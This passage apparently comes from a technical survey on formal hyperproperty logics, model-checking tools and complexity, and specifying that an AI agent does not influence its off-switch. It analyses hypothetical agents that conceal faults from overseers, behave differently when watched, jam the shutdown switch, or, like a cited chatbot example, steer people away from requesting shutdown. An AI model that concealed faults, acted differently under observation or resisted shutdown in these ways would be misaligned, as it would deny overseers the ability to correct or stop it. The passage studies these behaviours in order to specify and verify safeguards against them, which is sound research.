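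In strategic noninterference, N still knows π in advance. Putting square brackets around the quantifiers removes this advantage by making all the plays inside them progress together. In [∀π. ∃π'] φ, the player who builds π' sees only the steps of π taken so far. Coenen and colleagues used this game, in which one player reveals a run while another builds the witness, to check HyperLTL formulas. HyperATL* can express the game as a formula. The bracketed formula implies the one without brackets, but the converse can fail when the witness depends on later events. A modeller can let the player who builds π' see n steps ahead by adding n blank steps to the start of the witness's copy of the system, so that the copy always runs n steps behind.

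The brackets also let the modeller compare runs that progress at different speeds. The modeller adds an agent that can pause the system at any step, but not forever. The system meets the requirement if this agent can line up the outputs of any two runs. An agent that writes one extra log entry when watched would pass, because the unwatched run can pause for a step. Beutner and Finkbeiner show that HyperATL* covers the largest part of asynchronous HyperLTL then known to be decidable.

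### When the high party can see

Generalized noninterference covers every sequence of high inputs but not how the high party chooses them. In an example that Beutner and Finkbeiner take from Wittbold and Johnson, a system holds a random bit b and reads a secret bit h. It outputs 1 if the two differ and 0 if they are equal, then draws a new b. Both outputs are possible for either value of h, so generalized noninterference holds. But if the person who enters h can see b, she can send any message by entering b to output 0 and the opposite of b to output 1.

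A requirement called nondeducibility of strategies rules this out. Again without low inputs, it is

¬∃π. ⟨⟨H⟩⟩π'. F ¬(o_π ↔ o_π').

There must be no possible sequence of outputs that H has a strategy to avoid. In the off-switch case, the agent is the high party, H, and the state of the switch is the output. Suppose the effect of the agent's action on the switch depends on a random bit in the same way. An agent that sees the bit before acting controls the switch completely, even though either action can lead to either outcome, depending on the bit.

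### Sharing and reusing strategies

HyperATL*_S, from Beutner and Finkbeiner's paper on strategy sharing, adds a list of pairs of agents to each quantifier. The agents in each pair must use the same strategy. For example, a formula can require a team of robots to reach a target as quickly as possible while all using the same strategy. Copies of one trained model also share a strategy if they all act on the same history.

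The two agents in a pair must belong to the same play and be on the same side of the quantifier. The logic therefore cannot require one overseer to follow the same strategy in two plays with different AI agents.

Strategy logic, which is older, can name strategies and reuse them in several plays, but it evaluates each temporal formula on one play at a time. It can require that a press eventually occurs in both of two plays or in neither, but not that the presses occur at the same step, so it could not rule out an agent that only delays its shutdown.

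Beutner and Finkbeiner (2024), in *Hyper Strategy Logic*, combine named strategies with named plays. A formula in their logic, HyperSL, first quantifies over strategies and then lists which strategy each agent uses in each play. For an agent and an overseer, "the agent cannot influence the button" becomes

∀x∀y∀z. G(p_π ↔ p_π') [π : (x, z), π' : (y, z)].

The agent follows x in play π and y in play π', and the overseer follows z in both. At every step, the switch must be in the same state in both plays.

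### An overseer who can see the agent

This formula fails whenever the overseer can see what the agent did and can still decide whether to press. Suppose x reports the fault, y conceals it, and z presses exactly when the agent has reported. The same strategy z then leads to a press in one play and not in the other, because the histories differ. The formula must hold for every overseer strategy, so z is enough to make it fail. A strategy of pressing only after concealment would also violate it. The failure therefore shows only that information can reach the overseer, which is true of any useful overseer.

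We can avoid this by building a fixed overseer strategy into the transition function, or by keeping the quantifier over z but restricting what the overseer can see. To compare the two, we can give the agent a third action, jamming the switch so that a press has no effect. The table shows whether the switch can end up in different states under different agent strategies.

| Agent's two strategies | Any overseer who sees the action | Overseer who presses after a report | Overseer who always presses | Any overseer who does not see the action |
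|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report, conceal | yes | yes | no | no |
| Report, jam | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Conceal, jam | yes | no | yes | yes |

The formula holds only if every answer in a column is "no", so it fails in all four columns. If jamming is impossible, only the first row remains, and the formula holds in the last two columns.

Fixing the strategy does not help if the overseer responds to reports, because a truthful report then counts as influence under the formula, as it did under the 1982 definition. The version with a restricted view is more informative. The overseer does the same thing in both plays, so any difference must come from what the agent did to the switch itself. This makes it a test for tampering that covers every overseer who cannot see the agent. It doesn't test whether the agent could persuade her not to press the switch, because she would have to hear from the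 agent. Other readings of influence compare the agent with a baseline instead of with every strategy it could follow.

Replacing ∀z with ∃z, placed before the other quantifiers, makes the requirement too weak. The formula then requires only that there be some overseer strategy the agent cannot affect, and a strategy of never pressing always meets that condition.

### Limited information is a hyperproperty

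In HyperSL, every strategy can use the full history of states, so the formula must include any limit on what an agent can observe. Beutner and Finkbeiner express this limit by comparing plays. The agent must take the same action after any two histories that look the same to it, which cannot be checked from one history alone.

For the formula, each state has to record the action that every agent has just taken. Let act(π, π') mean that the overseer's last action is the same in both plays, and view(π, π') that the current states look the same to her. Her strategy z respects her restricted view if

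∀u∀u'. (X act(π, π')) W ¬view(π, π') [π : (u, z), π' : (u', z)].

Whatever strategies u and u' the agent follows, the overseer must choose the same action at every step until she sees a difference between the plays. The formula uses the "next" operator because her action appears in the state after the one in which she chooses it. The condition covers only histories that can occur when she follows z, but these are the only histories in any play she takes part in. Adding the condition as an assumption about z gives the version of the off-switch formula in the last column of the table.

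This has the same form as the repaired observation requirement, which compares an agent's actions in two runs until the runs' faults first differ. Under that requirement, the agent must therefore act as if it could see the fault but not the watcher. An agent would meet the requirement if the watcher were hidden from it, or if it noticed her but ignored her.

### What an algorithm can decide

An algorithm can check any HyperATL*_S formula on a finite game. It starts with an automaton that reads all the plays in parallel and accepts them if they satisfy the body of the formula. It then removes the plays one by one, starting with the innermost, by simulating the game and trying one action at a time for each agent. Some choice of actions must work for the coalition's agents, and every choice must work for the others. This gives the same answer as choosing whole strategies in advance because every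 agent can see the full state of the game.

Before removing a play, the algorithm may have to convert the automaton into one that is doubly exponentially larger. Checking a formula with n nested quantifiers can therefore take time that grows as a tower of 2n exponentials, while in HyperLTL each quantifier alternation adds only one exponential. Most of the requirements that Beutner and Finkbeiner consider use few plays.

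No algorithm can check every HyperSL formula, because HyperSL can express limited information and checking strategy logic with limited information was already known to be undecidable. Beutner and Finkbeiner identify a decidable fragment, HyperSL[SPE], in which the quantifiers divide into consecutive blocks and each block supplies the strategies for one play. The algorithm can then remove a play and discard its strategies. The worst-case time for m blocks is a tower of 2m exponentials. The fragment includes all the formulas translated from HyperATL*_S and can express requirements that HyperATL*_S cannot. If the order of the quantifiers prevents such a division, checking is undecidable in general, even with two plays and four strategies.

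The off-switch formula is outside the fragment because both plays use z. It can still be checked, because x, y and z are all universally quantified. A violation consists of two plays that differ in p and that a single overseer strategy could have produced. One strategy could have produced both exactly when she acts the same in them for as long as they look the same to her. The requirement is therefore equivalent to a HyperLTL formula about two runs of the game:

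∀π∀π'. ((X act(π, π')) W ¬view(π, π')) → G(p_π ↔ p_π').

This works whether she sees everything, nothing or something in between, but not for the version with ∃z, where one strategy has to be right for every pair of plays at once.

Developers may ask a question of that harder kind about the agent itself, namely whether any strategy does a given job and also meets the observation requirement. The set of all plays possible under that one strategy must satisfy a hyperproperty. Beutner and Finkbeiner deliberately left quantifiers over such strategies out of HyperATL*. With them, checking would include the problem of constructing a system from a HyperLTL formula, which is undecidable even for simple formulas without quantifier alternation.

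### Experiments with HyMASMC

Beutner and Finkbeiner implemented their algorithms in a tool called HyMASMC. They first compared it with an existing tool, MCMAS-SL[1G], with a time limit of one hour. The tools checked whether a scheduler has a strategy under which no agent waits forever, which is a requirement about single plays.

| States | Reachable states | MCMAS-SL[1G] | HyMASMC |
|---|---|---|---|
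| 72 | 9 | 0.11 s | 0.41 s |
| 432 | 21 | 6.64 s | 2.06 s |
| 2,592 | 49 | 322.7 s | 24.3 s |
| 15,552 | 113 | over 1 hour | 347.1 s |

Beutner and Finkbeiner had no other tool to compare theirs with on hyperproperties. They generated random formulas from templates, such as "this coalition reaches the target sooner than that one", and checked them on standard models of systems such as card games and protocols. Most HyperATL*_S formulas took less than a second, and the slowest took 58.7 seconds on the scheduler model, which has 2,592 states. The tool failed on only one model, a software development process with about 15,000 states, which was too large for its automata. In later tests with HyperSL formulas, it failed on the same model and averaged between 0.3 and 32.6 seconds on the others. Beutner and Finkbeiner do not claim that every formula describes a realistic requirement for its model.

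Another test used a planning problem in which a robot has to reach a goal as fast as in any possible play, while an adversary pushes it around. Checking took 14.2 seconds with 40 states, 104.6 seconds with 110, and more than the two-minute limit with 120. The off-switch game above has fewer than ten states, but a model of an agent working on a real computer would have far more than 15,000.

### Games with probabilities

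None of these logics distinguishes a likely outcome from an unlikely one. *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Gerlach, Löding and Ábrahám, 2025) proposes HyperSt², a logic for comparing the probabilities of events in different plays. Its games are turn-based, so only one agent chooses at each step. Each action determines the probability of each possible next state, and strategies may also choose actions at random.

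One of their formulas expresses that a player has an optimal strategy. It compares two plays with the same opponent strategy and requires the probability of reaching a target to be at least as high in the first as in the second. The off-switch requirement can take the same form. For any two agent strategies, and any overseer strategy used in both plays, the probability that the switch is eventually pressed must be the same in both.

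This version rejects the concealer even when the overseer makes both kinds of mistake, a case in which the HyperLTL formulas accepted it. If the game models the overseer as a chance event with the earlier error rates, concealing a fault lowers the probability of a press from 0.901 to 0.01, so the requirement fails. But if the overseer is a player who can see the agent, HyperSt² has the same difficulty as HyperSL, because she has some strategy that reacts to what she sees.

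No algorithm can check every HyperSt² formula if strategies can use unlimited memory and random choices. The problem is decidable if the strategies' memory has a fixed limit. For memoryless deterministic strategies, which always choose the same action in the same state, Gerlach and colleagues show that checking can be done in exponential time and is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of computer memory.

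The restriction to memoryless strategies excludes many possible agents. An agent that conceals only its third fault needs to count faults, and one that behaves well for a week after an inspection needs to remember the inspection. A modeller can include such agents by recording the fault count or the inspection date in the state, but the model then has more states. A language model that responds to its whole transcript would need a separate state for every transcript that could affect its next action.

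## What model checking of hyperproperties costs

Model checking means deciding by algorithm whether a finite system satisfies a formula. This is possible for every HyperLTL formula and every finite Kripke structure. The computation required depends mainly on quantifier alternation, the number of times the formula switches between "for all" and "there is". The observation requirement has no alternation, generalized noninterference has one, and the formula for the stronger counterfactual "would" has two.

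### From a formula to an automaton

The basic algorithm, as Finkbeiner describes it, uses Büchi automata, which are finite-state machines that read infinite sequences. A Büchi automaton may have several possible moves for the same input, and it accepts a sequence if some choice of moves visits an accepting state infinitely often. To compare two runs, the automaton reads them together, one step of each at a time.

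Take the repaired observation requirement, ∀π∀π'. (a_π ↔ a_π') W ¬(f_π ↔ f_π'), and the switcher, whose Kripke structure has five states.

1. Negate the formula so that it describes an error: ∃π∃π'. (f_π ↔ f_π') U ((f_π ↔ f_π') ∧ ¬(a_π ↔ a_π')). There are two runs whose faults agree up to and including a step where their actions differ.
2. Build an automaton for the part without quantifiers. Two states are enough here. The automaton stays in "no difference yet" while faults and actions both agree. If the faults agree and the actions differ, it moves to "violation", which is accepting, and stays there. If the faults differ before that, it has no move and rejects.
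3. Remove the innermost quantifier, ∃π'. Each new state pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the switcher, so that π' can only follow the switcher's transitions. Then drop π' from the input. The result has at most 2 × 5 = 10 states, and it accepts a run π if some run of the switcher can serve as π'.
4. Remove ∃π in the same way. This gives at most 50 states, with no input left to read.
5. Search for a reachable loop through an accepting state. If there is one, it supplies the two runs that violate the requirement.

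The search finds the runs 1010 and 1101 for the switcher. It never reaches "violation" for the reporter or the concealer, so both meet the requirement.

### Where the exponential arises

Removing an "exists" quantifier only multiplies the number of states. A formula such as noninference, which has the form ∀π∃π'. ψ, is harder to check. Its negation holds when some run π has no witness π'. The algorithm can build an automaton for ψ and remove ∃π' as before, but the resulting automaton accepts the runs that do have a witness. To find the runs that don't, the algorithm needs the complement, an automaton that accepts exactly the runs this one rejects.

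The original automaton accepts if any choice of moves succeeds, so its complement may accept only if every choice fails. The complement therefore has to track the set of all states the original could be in. An automaton with n states has 2ⁿ such sets, about a million for 20 states and a trillion for 40, and infinite sequences require tracking more information. Each further alternation of quantifiers requires another complement, of an automaton that may already be exponentially large. Neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind need no complement between them.

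The memory needed grows more slowly than the automaton, because an algorithm can generate the states during the search instead of storing them all. Writing down one set of n states takes only n bits. Clarkson and colleagues express the general bound with a function for towers of exponentials:

g(0, n) = n and g(j, n) = c^g(j−1, n), for some constant c > 1.

For a fixed formula with k ≥ 1 alternations and a system with n states, memory of order g(k − 1, n) is enough. With c = 2 and n = 10, g(k − 1, n) is 10 for one alternation, 1,024 for two, and a number with 309 digits for three. Without alternation, memory proportional to log n is enough, since the algorithm only has to store each run's current state.

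The complexity of model checking is one exponential higher in the length of the formula than in the size of the system, but systems are usually much larger than formulas. Clarkson and colleagues knew of no security policy that needed more than one quantifier alternation.

### The shape of the system

The worst case requires a system with loops. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner, 2018) also covers trees, where every state has only one way in, and acyclic graphs, where paths may merge but never return to an earlier state. In both, a final state may still repeat forever. The table shows how the complexity depends on the size of the system when the formula is fixed.

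| Quantifiers | Trees | Acyclic graphs | General graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alternation | L | NL | NL |
| One alternation | L | NP if ∃ comes first, coNP if ∀ does | PSPACE |
| k alternations | L | Σₖᵖ if ∃ comes first, Πₖᵖ if ∀ does | (k − 1)-EXPSPACE |

The names stand for classes of problems, and each problem in the table is among the hardest in its class:

- L: memory proportional to the logarithm of the system's size is enough, which allows a fixed number of pointers to states.
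- NL: the same memory is enough for an algorithm that may guess, for example which transition to follow.
- NP and coNP: a "yes" answer (NP) or a "no" answer (coNP) has a short proof that a computer can check quickly.
- Σₖᵖ and Πₖᵖ: these extend NP and coNP to k rounds of proposals and replies.
- PSPACE: memory polynomial in the size of the system is enough, though known algorithms may take exponential time.
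- (k − 1)-EXPSPACE: the memory needed can grow as a tower of k − 1 exponentials.

Trees take little computation to check because each run ends in its own final state, so a tree has no more runs than states and an algorithm can try every combination of runs. All the agents in the fault example are trees. In an acyclic graph whose branches rejoin, twenty two-way choices in a row produce about a million runs from about sixty states, and a graph with loops can have infinitely many runs.

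Acyclic systems occur in practice. Bonakdarpour mentions security protocols such as TLS, which go through a finite sequence of phases. An agent with a fixed step limit is also acyclic if each state records the step number.

### Copies of the system

For formulas without quantifier alternation, most tools use self-composition, which combines one copy of the system for each quantified run. Two copies of a system with 10⁶ states have up to 10¹² joint states, and visiting all 10¹² at a million per second takes about eleven and a half days. Each additional run multiplies the maximum number of joint states by a million. Checking that a program leaks at most ten bits requires comparing 1,025 runs, which is infeasible with this method.

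Symbolic tools avoid listing states by using logical formulas to represent whole sets of them. They describe the system as a circuit whose memory consists of one-bit latches. Twenty latches can represent 10⁶ states, and two copies of the system need only forty latches. MCHyper, one such tool, joins the copies to a small circuit that detects violations and passes the result to an ordinary hardware checker. *AutoHyper* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2023) reports that MCHyper can handle circuits with thousands of latches. Checking time depends on the circuit's logic as well as its size. In its basic form, MCHyper does not support quantifier alternation.

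A newer tool has the same restriction but generates joint states only as the search reaches them. Gonzalez, Jensen and colleagues (*TAPAAL HyperLTL*, 2025) built it for Petri nets, which model systems where many things happen at once. They tested it on 260 real computer networks with 3,900 formulas, for example to check whether three routes between two points could avoid sharing a link. Each check was limited to fifteen minutes and 2 GB of memory. For formulas about four routes, ordinary self-composition ran out of time on more than half of the queries that the new tool solved. The new tool was faster than MCHyper on about 60% of queries, but MCHyper solved many queries on which the new tool ran out of time.

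In a second test, the formulas compared the delays on two routes. Multiplying all the delays by 255 barely changed the new tool's running time but slowed MCHyper considerably, because MCHyper works on circuits, which have to encode each number in separate bits.

### Finding the witness

Several methods handle formulas of the form "for every run there is another run" without building a complement. One uses the game described earlier, in which one player reveals π step by step while the other builds the witness π'. If the second player has a winning strategy, the formula is true. If the user writes this strategy by hand, only an alternation-free formula is left to check, even on large circuits. An algorithm can also search for the strategy in time polynomial in the size of the system.

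This method gives up completeness, since the formula may be true even when the second player cannot win. Coenen and colleagues address this with prophecy variables. Consider again ∀π∃π'. (X a_π) ↔ a_π', where the witness must match the next step of π before that step is known. We add a variable p to the system that can be true or false at any time and affects nothing else, and change the formula to

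∀π∃π'. (p_π ↔ X a_π) → ((X a_π) ↔ a_π').

The player who builds π must now announce the next step in p. If the announcement is wrong, the formula is true anyway, so the other player can safely copy p into a. Every original run still occurs with a correct announcement, so the new formula is true exactly when the old one is. Finding suitable prophecies automatically has worked only for very small systems and a restricted class of formulas.

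Another method, bounded checking, unfolds the system to a fixed number of steps. The tool HyperQB, also called HyperQube, translates the result into a logical formula with quantifiers over true and false, and gives it to a solver. It makes pessimistic assumptions about later steps to prove a formula and optimistic ones to refute it. Under pessimistic assumptions, no formula that begins with G ("always") can be true, so the tool can never prove generalized noninterference, whose body begins with G. Macedo and Pacheco note that a later version of the method can follow loops for formulas with one quantifier alternation, but HyperQB does not include it.

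AutoHyper, by contrast, can in principle decide every HyperLTL formula. For ∀π∃π'. ψ, it builds the automaton that accepts every run with a witness, as in the basic algorithm, and then checks whether that automaton accepts all runs of the system. This is a language inclusion problem, for which specialised tools exist. The worst case is as bad as building the complement, but an inclusion tool can often stop after exploring only a small part of the complement. The method avoids one complement per formula, so AutoHyper still has to build the others when a formula has more alternations. It also lists every state of the system instead of representing the states symbolically.

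### What the tools have managed

The first model checker for HyperLTL, a prototype from 2014, could check systems with up to ten states in about ten seconds but did not scale to a thousand states. The next table compares AutoHyper, run on a small desktop computer, with HyperQube. The bakery algorithm makes processes take turns by ticket number. It was tested for whether it treats them symmetrically, and it does not. SNARK is a data structure shared by several processes, and it has a known bug. In the grid problems, the task is to find a robot's shortest path, or a path that still works under disturbances.

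| Problem | States | AutoHyper | HyperQube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery, 3 processes | 167 | 16.2 s | 1.7 s |
| Bakery, 5 processes | 996 | 282.1 s | 17.3 s |
| SNARK | 4,941 | 96.1 s | 618.0 s |
| Shortest path, 20 × 20 grid | 188 | 1.5 s | 168.1 s |
| Shortest path, 60 × 60 grid | 404 | 88.8 s | over 20 min |
| Robust path, 60 × 60 grid | 1,852 | 3.7 s | over 20 min |

The number of states is a poor guide to running time. On the bakery problems, AutoHyper spent up to 98% of its time translating the formula into an automaton. The comparison also favours HyperQube, because Beutner and Finkbeiner told it in advance how many steps to unfold and whether to look for a proof or a violation. Even so, they found that HyperQube had given the wrong answer on two of the original benchmarks.

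They also checked random formulas with one to four alternations. Running times rose with each alternation, but far more slowly than in the theoretical worst case. Later complementations took barely longer than earlier ones, and sometimes less time, because the intermediate automata stayed much smaller than their worst-case size. Random formulas may be easier to check than useful ones, so these results are only weak evidence about formulas such as counterfactual requirements.

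In random tests, the formula was true in 61.1% of cases. Without any prophecies, the game method proved it in 60.4% of all cases, or about 99% of those where it was true. In theory, the method should also scale better than AutoHyper to large systems, but the existing implementation did not.

Other recent work makes the tools easier to use. In late 2025 Macedo and Pacheco connected AutoHyper and HyperQB to Alloy, a language for describing designs at a high level. One of their models was the conference system described earlier. They checked it for up to three reviewers and three articles, so a positive result covers only systems within those limits.

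### The size of an AI system

An agent built on a language model has far more states than any of these systems, since it may need a separate state for every transcript. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (pieces of words) allows 50,000 transcripts of a single token, ten times the number of states in SNARK. It allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ transcripts of 1,000 tokens.

A circuit could store such a transcript in 16,000 latches, at 16 bits per token, which is not too far from what symbolic tools handle. But the circuit would also have to compute the next token. A model with ten billion weights performs roughly ten billion multiplications for each token, and self-composition would require two copies of that logic.

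Developers can instead check a small model that leaves out details of the agent. If the model can produce every run of the agent, and perhaps others, then the agent is a refinement of the model, and any alternation-free ∀ requirement that the model meets also holds for the agent. Requirements with witnesses take more computation to check and may not carry over to the agent.

### Monitoring a running system

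Runtime monitoring needs no model of the system, because it checks the runs that actually occur. A monitor for a trace property follows each run with an automaton and can discard the run when it ends. A monitor for a hyperproperty may have to keep the run, because one that looks harmless on its own may violate the requirement together with a later one.

In the fault example, the monitor needs very little memory because f has only two values. It can record which action it has seen for each value and raise an alarm if it later sees the other action for that value. If every conversation with an agent can bring a new input, the monitor has to store each input with the agent's response. *Deciding Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Hahn, 2016) points out that an automaton reading one run at a time would have to carry an infinite amount of information from each run to the next.

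The basic monitoring algorithm for ∀π∀π'. ψ, where ψ is a safety property, stores all earlier runs. During a new run, the monitor keeps one automaton state for each pair that includes that run and updates them at every step. With 10,000 runs stored, each step of the next run requires 10,000 comparisons if the order of the runs in a pair doesn't matter, and about twice as many if it does. Monitoring tools reduce the work by storing the runs in a tree, so that shared beginnings are stored only once. Merging shared endings as well saves more space but produces an acyclic graph, on which formulas with quantifier alternation are harder to check.

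Sometimes several runs happen in parallel, for example when someone starts copies of a program with different secret inputs. The number of runs is then fixed, and the monitor can compare them step by step without storing past runs.

Bonakdarpour describes a real leak that only a comparison of executions can reveal. The conference system EDAS showed authors a table of their submissions. In the session column, an accepted paper had the entry "not yet assigned" and a rejected paper had an empty entry. Two other papers were officially still pending, but one had "not yet assigned" and the other had nothing, so the author could infer both decisions. A separate execution of the program produced each row, and no row was suspicious by itself.

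Like the outside observer described earlier, a monitor can find violations of this kind but cannot prove that there are none. It also cannot establish that a hyperliveness requirement, such as generalized noninterference, has been violated. For an agent that acts at random, one pair of differing runs proves little, and statistical tests are more informative.

### Is the specification consistent?

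Before checking any system, developers may want to know whether a specification can be met. A formula is satisfiable if some non-empty set of runs satisfies it. Developers can also use satisfiability to compare two versions of a requirement, because the first implies the second exactly when no set of runs satisfies the first and violates the second.

Finkbeiner and Hahn show that the answer depends on the order of the quantifiers:

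- If all quantifiers are ∀, the problem is no harder than for LTL. Any single run from a satisfying set also satisfies the formula alone, so we can erase the run variables and test an LTL formula. With only ∃, we give each run its own copy of the basic facts, which again leaves an LTL formula. Both problems are in PSPACE.
- If all ∃ come before all ∀, it is enough to consider the runs that the ∃ quantifiers choose, and to try every way of assigning them to the ∀ variables. With m of the former and n of the latter there are mⁿ combinations. The problem is in EXPSPACE, or in PSPACE if n has a fixed limit.
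- If an ∃ follows a ∀, no algorithm can decide every case.

An algorithm can decide whether one alternation-free requirement implies another. For example, it can confirm that the repaired observation requirement implies the original translation, and that the converse fails.

Satisfiability alone is a weak test of an observation requirement, though, because a system with only one run always meets it. A better test adds ∃ quantifiers that require both a watched and an unwatched run with a fault. All the ∃ quantifiers still come first, so the problem remains decidable.

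Formulas with the quantifier order ∀∃ are so much harder because they can force a system to have infinitely many runs. Suppose a formula requires a run whose only fault is at step 1 and, for every run, another whose only fault comes one step later. No finite set of runs satisfies both conditions. Finkbeiner and Hahn use formulas of this type to encode a known undecidable problem.

Fortin, Kuijer and colleagues (2025) show in *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable, HyperCTL\* Is Even Harder* that the general HyperLTL satisfiability problem is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a program ever stops. The halting problem is undecidable, but every "yes" can be confirmed by running the program until it stops. For HyperLTL satisfiability, no procedure can confirm every "yes" or every "no". The problem is complete for Σ¹₁, the class of questions that ask whether there is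 an infinite sequence of numbers with a given property, where the property can be defined by any formula of ordinary arithmetic.

Partial methods exist for checking whether a formula is satisfiable. A search limited to finite sets of runs that end in repeating loops will eventually find a set that satisfies the formula, if one exists. If the body of the formula is a safety property, a procedure can eventually confirm that an unsatisfiable formula is unsatisfiable.

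Fortin and colleagues also prove that, for any n of at least one, no algorithm can decide whether a formula has an equivalent with at most n quantifier alternations. So there is no general way to find out whether a requirement that is hard to check has an equivalent formulation that is easier to check.

### Building a system from the specification

Synthesis constructs a system that meets a specification, or reports that none exists. HyperLTL synthesis is undecidable even if all quantifiers are ∀. Two ∀ quantifiers can require each part of a system to use only its own inputs, and synthesizing several parts that must cooperate with different information was already known to be undecidable. The problem is decidable for formulas with only ∃ quantifiers, or with any number of ∃ followed by a single ∀, but the observation requirement has neither form.

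Finkbeiner describes two ways to make synthesis decidable by limiting the possible solutions. Bounded synthesis looks for a system with at most a given number of states and then raises the limit. Controller synthesis starts from a model of everything that could happen and may delete only the transitions the designer controls.

The coin-tossing agent, with all eight runs of the fault example, can serve as such a starting model. The designer controls the agent's action but not the fault or the watcher. If every fault must lead to a report, we first delete the two runs in which the agent conceals a fault. The other six still violate the observation requirement, because the agent may take either action when there is no fault. Allowing only one action when there is no fault leaves four runs. The result is the reporter if that action is to report, or the agent that reports only real faults if it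 is to conceal.

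## Specifying that an agent does not influence its off-switch

Before a tool can check an off-switch requirement, somebody has to write the requirement as a formula. The usual starting point is a list of five demands that Soares and colleagues make of an agent's utility function:

1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down after a press.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
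3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. It gives the agent an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises the programmers' original utility function.

The demands are about incentives, so they must be restated in terms of behaviour, which is all that a formula about runs can describe. Demand 1 then becomes the trace property G(press → F off). Demand 4 also becomes a trace property if each run records which subagents are active and "off" means that all of them have stopped. Demand 5 involves comparing the agent's strategy with others, since an agent maximises something only if no other strategy would have achieved more. Demands 2 and 3 together require that the agent neither prevent nor cause a press, which can be expressed only by comparing runs.

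Demand 1 cannot replace the comparison, because an agent that prevents every press meets it automatically. A looser definition also fails to rule out influence on the off-switch. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) requires only that an agent shut down eventually, and acknowledges that such an agent may resist for a while and inappropriately influence the decision to shut it down.

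### Three readings in the fault world

In the fault example, people press the switch exactly when there is a fault and the agent reports it. "The agent does not influence the press" can then mean at least three things.

The closed-loop reading compares the agent's own runs with each other, including people's reactions to it:

∀π∀π'. (p_π ↔ p_π') W ¬(f_π ↔ f_π').

The formula requires any two runs to agree on the press for as long as they agree on the fault. The reporter passes because every fault leads to a press. The concealer passes because nobody ever presses, so the formula accepts an agent that suppresses every press. The switcher fails because its runs 1010 and 1101 have the same fault but only one has a press. The formula therefore detects the watcher's effect on the switch by way of the agent. Eight of the sixteen deterministic agents pass, four that report every fault and four that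 conceal every fault.

The baseline reading compares the agent's runs with those of a default behaviour. As in the earlier comparison with the reporter, both sets of runs go into one system, and a flag b becomes true only in the default runs:

∀π∀π'. (G ¬b_π ∧ F b_π') → ((p_π ↔ p_π') W ¬(f_π ↔ f_π')).

If the default is honest reporting, the concealer fails, because a fault leads to a press in the default run but not in the concealer's own run. If the default is silence, no default run contains a press, so the concealer passes and the reporter fails.

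The ability reading requires that nothing the agent could do would change the press. The closed-loop formula must therefore hold on all eight runs possible in this world, not only those the agent produces. The runs 1001 and 1010 violate it, so every agent fails. As with the HyperSL formula, the result depends on the overseers and the switch, and the agent could pass only if people ignored its reports.

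| Reading | Reporter | Concealer | Switcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | passes | passes | fails |
| Baseline: honest reporting | passes | fails | fails |
| Baseline: silence | fails | passes | fails |
| Ability | fails | fails | fails |

Of the eight agents that pass the closed-loop reading, four pass with honest reporting as the baseline and the other four pass with silence. Nothing in the runs favours either group. Choosing honest reporting means deciding that people are entitled to hear about faults, and the formula only applies that decision. Soares and colleagues' model also leaves the decision open, since it assumes a "default" action without a rule for choosing it.

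Banning only prevention, as Thorstad does, still requires choosing a baseline. This ban replaces p_π ↔ p_π' in the formula with p_π' → p_π, so the agent's run must have a press whenever the default run has one. The reporter then passes with either baseline. But if the baseline is silence, the default run has no presses, so every agent passes, including the concealer.

The formula compares two runs only while f matches, so f should record only facts that the agent cannot affect, such as a defect that was there from the start. Suppose instead that f records current faults, that people press the off-switch one step after a report, and that a concealed fault causes another fault in the meantime. By the time of the press, the concealer's run has different faults from the default run, so the formula no longer compares them.

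If the baseline is honest reporting, the requirement in this small world is equivalent to the trace property G(p ↔ f), because we know that honest reporting leads to a press exactly when there is a fault. Comparing the agent with the baseline is worth the extra work when nobody can specify in advance how people would respond to an honest report.

### Influence only through reports

An obvious repair is to permit influence through reports and ban every other route, much as intransitive noninterference does. We again consider everything the agent could do, but compare two runs only while they have the same faults and the same reports:

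∀π∀π'. (p_π ↔ p_π') W ¬((f_π ↔ f_π') ∧ (a_π ↔ a_π')).

The fault world satisfies this formula because the fault and the agent's action together determine the press. If the agent could also jam the switch, as in the earlier game, the formula would fail, because two runs with a reported fault would differ in p if the switch were jammed in only one of them. The formula still depends on what the agent could do, so an agent that could jam the switch but never does would fail along with one that does.

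The concealer passes in the original world. It still passes if we require reports to be true, because an agent can conceal a fault by saying nothing. To reject the concealer, we have to add the rule that every fault gets a report, G(f → ¬a), which moves the value judgement from the baseline into a rule about what the agent must say. Exactly four deterministic agents obey this rule, the same four that pass with honest reporting as the baseline.

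That rule is hard to write for a more complex environment. An agent that knows a hundred facts can steer its overseers by choosing which ten to mention, so someone has to decide which facts the overseers need.

### Human control as a causal definition

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) replaces the baseline with an explicit utility U, which measures how good the outcome is for the human. It uses a structural causal model in which the agent's strategy supplies the equations for the decision variables. The agent makes an early decision, the human then may request shutdown, and the agent makes a later decision that affects whether it shuts down. The running example is a chatbot trained to keep a person talking. It could shape the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window after being asked.

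An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if we set the human's request to "shut down", the agent shuts down with probability 1.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect a worse result from letting the agent continue than from stopping it.
- Caution: the expected utility of shutdown is at least zero.

In the obedience condition, "set" means that the request comes from an intervention in the model. An agent that prevents every request therefore doesn't pass automatically, as it would with the trace property. Caution closes another loophole, in which an agent makes itself indispensable so that a vigilant human has no reason to stop it.

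Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent has non-negative expected utility for the human. When continuing looks worse than stopping, the human asks the agent to stop, and it does. In all other situations, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The overall result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, which has non-negative expected utility by the caution condition.

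The concealer can meet this definition. Suppose that 5% of machines have a fault, that running a sound machine is worth 1 and running a faulty one is worth −9, and that shutdown is worth 0. The overseer sees only whether a fault report arrives, and the agent shuts down if she presses. The concealer never reports, so she should expect 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 from letting the machine run, which is more than the 0 from shutdown. She therefore has no reason to press and counts as vigilant, and the concealer passes all three conditions. The reporter also passes, but its expected utility is 0.95 because every faulty machine stops.

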